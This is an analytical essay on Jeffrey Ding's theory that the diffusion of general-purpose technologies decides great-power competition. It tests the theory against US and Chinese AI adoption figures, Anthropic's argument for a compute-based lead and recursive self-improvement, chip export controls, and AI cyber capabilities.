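Ding told EIG (2024), an American research group, that the "big three" general-purpose technologies are usually the steam engine, electricity and the computer, and that they often match the three industrial revolutions. His own cases include only the computer from that list. He credits iron machinery in Britain's case and machine tools in the case of the United States.

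There is a good reason for this. If such technologies take decades to pay off, electricity came too late to explain why the United States had overtaken Britain before 1914. But it leaves Ding a lot of freedom in choosing technologies. His thesis lists iron, the steam engine and the factory system as candidates for the first industrial revolution, and also lists iron and steam as possible leading sectors. A historian who already knows which country won, and when, can choose the candidate whose timing fits.

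Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, objected that the theory is useful only in retrospect. It applies to the contest between the United States and China only if AI turns out to be the next general-purpose technology. If green energy spread more widely instead, different institutions would probably matter. Ding replied that prediction is difficult but not hopeless. He cited Sergio Petralia's method, which finds all the patents that use a technology's vocabulary and counts the technical fields they belong to. This could identify candidates before the outcome is known, but it only measures how widely inventors draw on a technology. A technology can appear in many patents long before it makes a hospital or a factory more productive.

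Wei and Solingen made a similar complaint about skill infrastructure. They wanted Ding to say in advance which institutions work, rather than infer that a country had the right ones because the technology spread there. Ding conceded that he does not specify this. He wrote that the institutions changed from evening lectures to university degrees, while their function of broadening engineering knowledge stayed the same. This is fair, but it makes the theory harder to refute. He suggested that decentralized education systems may adapt better, which at least could be checked against countries he has not studied.

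### Japan's size

David Kang, of the University of Southern California, thought Japan was too small to be a good test. He put its population at little more than a third of America's, so each Japanese person would have had to produce almost three times as much as an American for the two economies to be the same size. Ding put the population at about half of America's and answered that he studies productivity among countries that are both large and efficient. He added that in the early 1990s Japan's GDP per head peaked at around 85 percent of the American level and its total GDP at 71 percent.

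Those two percentages can't be based on the same prices. A country with half as many people and 85 percent of the income per head would have an economy about 43 percent as large. The higher figure for total GDP probably reflects the strong yen of those years. Kang is therefore right that Japan was unlikely to match the United States in total economic size. His objection is weaker against the productivity comparison, in which Japan came within 5 percent of the US level and then fell back.

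### What the theory implies for AI

If AI follows the earlier pattern, its largest effects on the balance of power will come from use across many industries over several decades. The theory doesn't include a date, but the American productivity surge that began around 1995 came about 24 years after the first microprocessor. The same lag would end in 2036 if counted from 2012, when neural networks began to win image recognition contests, and in 2046 if counted from ChatGPT's release in 2022. Drezner pointed out that few politicians plan that far ahead. Ding replied that they can at least avoid harmful steps, such as shutting out the Chinese students who add to America's supply of AI engineers.

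Ding thinks the United States has the advantage in skill infrastructure. He expects it to place computer scientists and AI specialists throughout its economy more effectively, and he sees China as further behind in software engineering and business use of computing than one would guess from its patents and research papers. China also has more ground to make up than Japan had at its peak. Between 2000 and 2017, China's total factor productivity never exceeded 43 percent of the American level. China could still catch up, since its GDP per head in 2018 was about 30 percent of America's, not far below the share from which Japan started in 1960. Kang added, citing Ding's own book, that productivity growth accounted for 78 percent of China's growth in GDP per head from 1978 to 2007.

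The American advantage matters only as long as spreading AI requires many skilled people. Wei and Solingen asked whether AI might be different because it replaces workers and could drive its own diffusion. Ding did not address this question in his reply.

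## Adoption figures and the dispute over an AGI race

If Ding is right about history, a comparison of the United States and China in AI should look first at how widely each country uses it. He first tried to measure this for technology in general. In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) argued that China has a diffusion deficit, meaning that it is much better at inventing technology than at adopting it. As a result, he argued, analysts who count patents, papers and research spending overrate China's prospects, as he thinks they did the Soviet Union's in the 1970s.

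### How Ding measured the deficit

Ding sorted the indicators in the World Intellectual Property Organization's 2020 Global Innovation Index into measures of innovation and measures of diffusion. For example, he counted the quality of a country's top three universities toward innovation, and links between businesses and universities toward diffusion. He then averaged each country's world ranks in each group and reported the results in his testimony to the USCC, *China’s Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (Ding, 2023). China's average rank was 13.8 on innovation, close to the United States' 11.9, but 47.2 on diffusion, compared with 26.9 for the United States.

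The United States also ranks lower on diffusion than on innovation, by 15 places compared with 33 for China, so some of China's drop probably comes from the choice of indicators. A measure based only on a country's three best universities favors very large countries, regardless of the quality of their other universities. This is partly Ding's point, though, since a few excellent institutions are weak evidence about small firms in the provinces.

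None of the indicators he names concerns AI itself, though the testimony does include figures on AI education. In 2020 and 2021, 159 American universities and 29 Chinese universities employed at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference. These figures relate to the supply of engineers and do not show how many firms use AI.

In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding applied the argument to large language models. Chinese laboratories released more than 100 of them in the first half of 2023, yet the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone saw an "impassable chasm" between the technology and its use. General models did poorly at specific industrial tasks, and adapting them was expensive. Ding pointed out that light use was common elsewhere too, with only 7 percent of Americans using ChatGPT daily in a 2024 survey.

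In the essay, he mainly compares American and Chinese firms' use of cloud computing, the renting of computing power and software over the internet, which many firms need to run AI. In 2018, over 85 percent of American firms used it, more than double the Chinese rate. Ding blames data rules and censorship, which cut small firms off from foreign services, and the reluctance of state-owned companies to let others hold their data. In May 2026 he repeated in ChinAI that the Chinese rate was half the American one, but did not give a year for the figure. Cloud use has also become a weaker proxy for AI use, because a factory can now download an open model and run it on its own machines.

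### What surveys of AI use show

*Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, by two researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS, compares three conflicting sets of figures on AI use. The table shows them alongside the broader measures.

| Measure | China | United States | Concerns AI itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average world rank on diffusion indicators, 2020 | 47.2 | 26.9 | No |
| Cloud adoption among firms, 2018 | Less than half the US rate | Over 85% | No |
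| Factory robots in operation, 2024 | 2,027,200 | 393,700 | Only in part |
| Organizations using generative AI, July 2024 | 83% | 65% | Yes |
| AI use in a McKinsey survey, March 2025 (Greater China and North America) | 56% | 57% | Yes |
| Working-age people using AI, November 2025 | 15.4% | 26.3% | Yes |

The United States leads most clearly on the measures least directly related to AI. Even in the 2024 survey, where China was well ahead on use, the United States was slightly ahead on full implementation.

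The November 2025 figures come from Microsoft, which estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in a given period. *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (Microsoft, 2026) explains that the company adjusts anonymized data from its own platforms for differences in devices and internet access. Coverage is limited in parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), so the Chinese figure could be quite inaccurate. The measure also counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses one all day.

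In the second quarter of 2026, 33 percent of working-age Americans used AI, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news item on Microsoft's figures. The United States ranked only 21st in the world. The United Arab Emirates ranked first with 70.1 percent, so it is hard to treat the ranking as a guide to national power.

### Targets, robots and open models

Beijing has given adoption a much larger place in its plans since Ding first wrote about the deficit. The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 calls for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 percent by 2027, in the translation by CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University. The figure for 2030 is 90 percent, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). The United States Studies Centre in Australia points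 out that there is no guidance on how officials should measure penetration. The targets show what the government wants, but because penetration is undefined, officials will find it easy to announce that they have met them.

Robot counts are better evidence because they cover machines already installed. China had more than five times as many factory robots as the United States in 2024. Per working-age person, its lead was about 16 percent, based on the populations implied by CSIS's figures. Many factory robots repeat fixed movements without any AI. Still, the count fits poorly with Ding's 2023 testimony, in which he listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt, citing sources from 2019 and 2020.

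Hao Chen, a research fellow at Harvard, agrees with Ding that using AI matters more than having the best model, but rates China's chances higher. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, he describes how local governments, state investors and large manufacturers together create a market for new machines. Several Chinese makers of humanoid robots have passed 1,000 units. Chen concedes that robot hands are still clumsy and that models trained on text are poorly suited to a factory floor, so he expects China's advantages to matter only if engineers solve these problems over the next five to ten years.

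*US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou, 2026) reproduces a RAND study of 1,181 AI developers that found a similar difference in emphasis. Chinese developers concentrate more on robotics, manufacturing and transport, and American ones more on software, health care and cybersecurity. But a developer's choice of market does not show that customers there have bought the product or gained from it.

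Chinese open-weight models have spread partly because Americans use them. Airbnb, for instance, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service. In Ding's terms, this is American diffusion of a Chinese invention. It supports his claim that a country can benefit from technology it did not invent, but it is not evidence of wide adoption in China.

By October 2026, many observers assumed China was ahead in AI adoption. In the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, explained why it might not be as far ahead as they thought.

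Ding's own position has changed little. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he wrote that the United States was training for a sprint to AGI when the real contest was a "diffusion marathon". He made the same case in December on Good Authority's podcast *Who will win the AI race?* (2025). In an interview early the next year, South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), he said the marathon would last decades and have no obvious finish line. His test was whether advances at Stanford or Tsinghua reached small businesses in Iowa or Qinghai. He credited the Trump administration with recognizing slow adoption as a bottleneck, but thought its policies had on balance hurt America's ability to spread AI.

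### Anthropic's case for a lead

Anthropic thinks there is much less time. Its *2028*, published on May 14, 2026, assumes that transformative AI, which the company pictures as a "country of geniuses in a data center", will have arrived by 2028.

Its argument begins with computing power. Most past gains in AI have come from using more of it. Anthropic does not think Chinese ingenuity can make up for a shortage of chips, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also require chips. As AI does more of the research, more chips will also mean more automated researchers. A country with a lead in chips would then gain a lead in algorithms, and each generation of models would help build the next. Anthropic expects an early advantage to last because of this process, called recursive self-improvement.

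China is far behind the United States in chips. By one estimate that Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories stay within months of American ones by smuggling chips, using overseas data centers and training on the outputs of American models (distillation). If Washington stopped all three, the United States might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

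A year or two could matter a great deal if armed forces can field a new AI capability "in weeks, not years", as Anthropic expects. AI would also shorten research in fields such as semiconductors and biotechnology. Anthropic cites its own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and chain them together without help. It argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had prepared. It adds that companies with a comfortable lead would feel less pressure to release models before testing them.

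Anthropic accepts a qualified version of the race framing. It warns that "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and it counts domestic adoption as one of four fronts, saying China could use adoption to make up for weaker models. But it ranks model intelligence above adoption, and Ding would reverse that order.

### Ding's reply, premise by premise

Ding answered in late May in ChinAI #360, where he compared Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma. He began with the two-year window. In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei had expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, but the company was now writing about 2028. Ding said he had heard since 2017 that AGI was two years away. This is a good reason to distrust precise dates but a weaker reason to expect a long wait, since a forecast can slip by a year and still be nearly right.

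Ding then disputed the premise that new capabilities will spread almost at once, citing the slow spread of earlier general-purpose technologies, including in armies. He and Allan Dafoe had found that electricity changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Anthropic's reference to "weeks" came from a discussion of how fast the two sides in Ukraine develop weapons, and Ding thinks people have exaggerated AI's role in drones there.

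The electricity case fits drone swarms and supply systems, which need equipment and trained people. It fits Anthropic's Mythos example less well, because a unit that already breaks into computer networks can start using a better model without rebuilding an army's supply lines.

A third premise is that China will adopt AI better than the United States if its models are about as good. Against this, Ding cited the diffusion deficit, the cloud figures and a forthcoming study in which he finds that the United States makes better joint use of technology, facilities and staff across its military and civilian industries. If he is right, the United States would be ahead in using AI even if the two countries' models were equally good. His evidence shows that Anthropic can't assume a Chinese advantage, but the surveys of AI use are too inconsistent to establish an American one. Anthropic also puts China's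 success at adoption in a scenario it calls hypothetical.

Ding also rejected the idea that the only possible futures are one in which democracies set the rules for AI and one in which authoritarian governments do. He worries about AI surveillance, but he sees a large step from China keeping pace in AI to repression taking hold around the world. He compared that prediction to the old hope that the internet would make countries democratic. He also didn't expect separate American and Chinese systems. The American search company Perplexity, for example, already offered subscribers Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

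In the footnotes, he conceded that a Chinese rule on reporting software flaws might require a laboratory to share a model like Mythos with the government, though he found the rule unclear. He also cited a theoretical paper on AI races in which extra competitors increase the danger at low capability but can reduce it at high capability, if teams keep their progress private. He called for more research on this and did not claim that close competition is safe.

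### Export controls and the time horizon

The dispute over dates directly affects the case for chip controls. If the decisive years end in 2028, delaying Chinese laboratories by even one year is valuable. Ding argues that if AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, the delay is worth less and the side effects matter more. The controls may lead China to build its own advanced chip industry sooner, and suppliers may reorganize so that later American controls have little effect on them.

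Chen reports that Chinese suppliers had less than 10 percent of their home market for AI chips before the controls of 2022 and nearly 50 percent three years later. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips long before the controls and still can't make enough. These claims are compatible, because a Chinese firm's market share rises when Nvidia has to leave, even if the total supply of good chips falls. The rise in market share therefore shows that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers, but it will take longer to see whether those customers' spending leads to chips that rival Nvidia's.

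The US government has since restricted one of the routes that Anthropic complained about. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Anthropic has taken up "pacing the frontier", the subject of a September 2026 essay by Amodei. Deliberately slowing down is compatible with its case for a lead, since a country that is 18 months ahead can wait longer without falling behind than one that is three months ahead. Using a lead to gain time also differs from racing to AGI as fast as possible.

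### What the figures of late 2026 add

American adoption figures mostly fit Ding's expectation of slow and shallow use. The share of businesses using AI stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. By December, *Fortune* reported a Census figure of a quarter. Gallup found that 53 percent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16 percent used it daily. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37 percent.

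NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports on another survey, which central banks and a university ran in four rich countries including the United States. About 70 percent of firms had adopted AI, but the effects on jobs and productivity were small. That adoption rate is about 50 points above the Census Bureau's 20 percent, a larger gap than any between China and the United States in the surveys above. Adoption figures can evidently depend more on who answers a survey and what counts as use than on the country.

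The models themselves have improved much faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In November Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s. An internal OpenAI model then disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology.

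These results make Ding's joke about AGI always being two years away look weaker than it did in May. They don't contradict his claim about diffusion, because a proof can be correct without changing how any hospital or factory works. An economy can adopt AI slowly while the best models improve quickly, as seems to be happening in late 2026. Faster progress also makes the three-month lag of Chinese open-weight models more serious, because models now improve more in three months than they did in 2024.

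### Power without wide adoption

Some AI capabilities could shift power even if most of the economy doesn't change. A cyberattack, for example, needs one capable group, a model and enough computers. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start, so a real target could be harder.

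Ding doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders. He cites Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and thinks its work with the AI model Mythos showed that many of its systems were already fairly secure. Mozilla also used the model to repair its software and fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. But Mozilla is not typical of most organizations. An attacker can pick one unrepaired system, while a country's defenders have to get repairs into thousands of companies and public offices. If Ding is right that organizations adopt AI slowly, attackers could have the advantage for a long time.

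His theory does not rule this out. Ding (2023) told the Senate intelligence committee that his argument was about economic growth and had "less bearing" on other ways AI could affect national security. In his testimony to the USCC that year, he accepted that analysts might rightly put innovation first when they study military power or control of supply chains. He tends to omit these limits when he presents the diffusion marathon as the competition that matters most.

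Automated AI research raises a similar difficulty, because only a few laboratories need to adopt it. Ding replies in ChinAI #360 by citing OpenAI's account of "harness engineering", an experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output. Their main job became designing the AI agents' working environment and incentives, and building feedback loops to monitor them. Ding asks readers to imagine making such changes across a whole economy or army, and concludes that it will take time.

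This is a sound answer to anyone who expects AI to spread itself through the economy overnight, and it partly answers the question that Wei and Solingen raised about his book. It is a much weaker answer to the prospect of recursive self-improvement inside a laboratory. OpenAI's engineers ran into organizational problems, changed how they worked and finished with a product that AI had written. An AI company has the staff, the chips and the motive to make such changes before almost anyone else, and better models may take over some of the cleaning up. A shortage of chips or research that proves hard to automate could still slow self-improvement, but Ding's evidence from factories and armies can't show how serious either obstacle would be.
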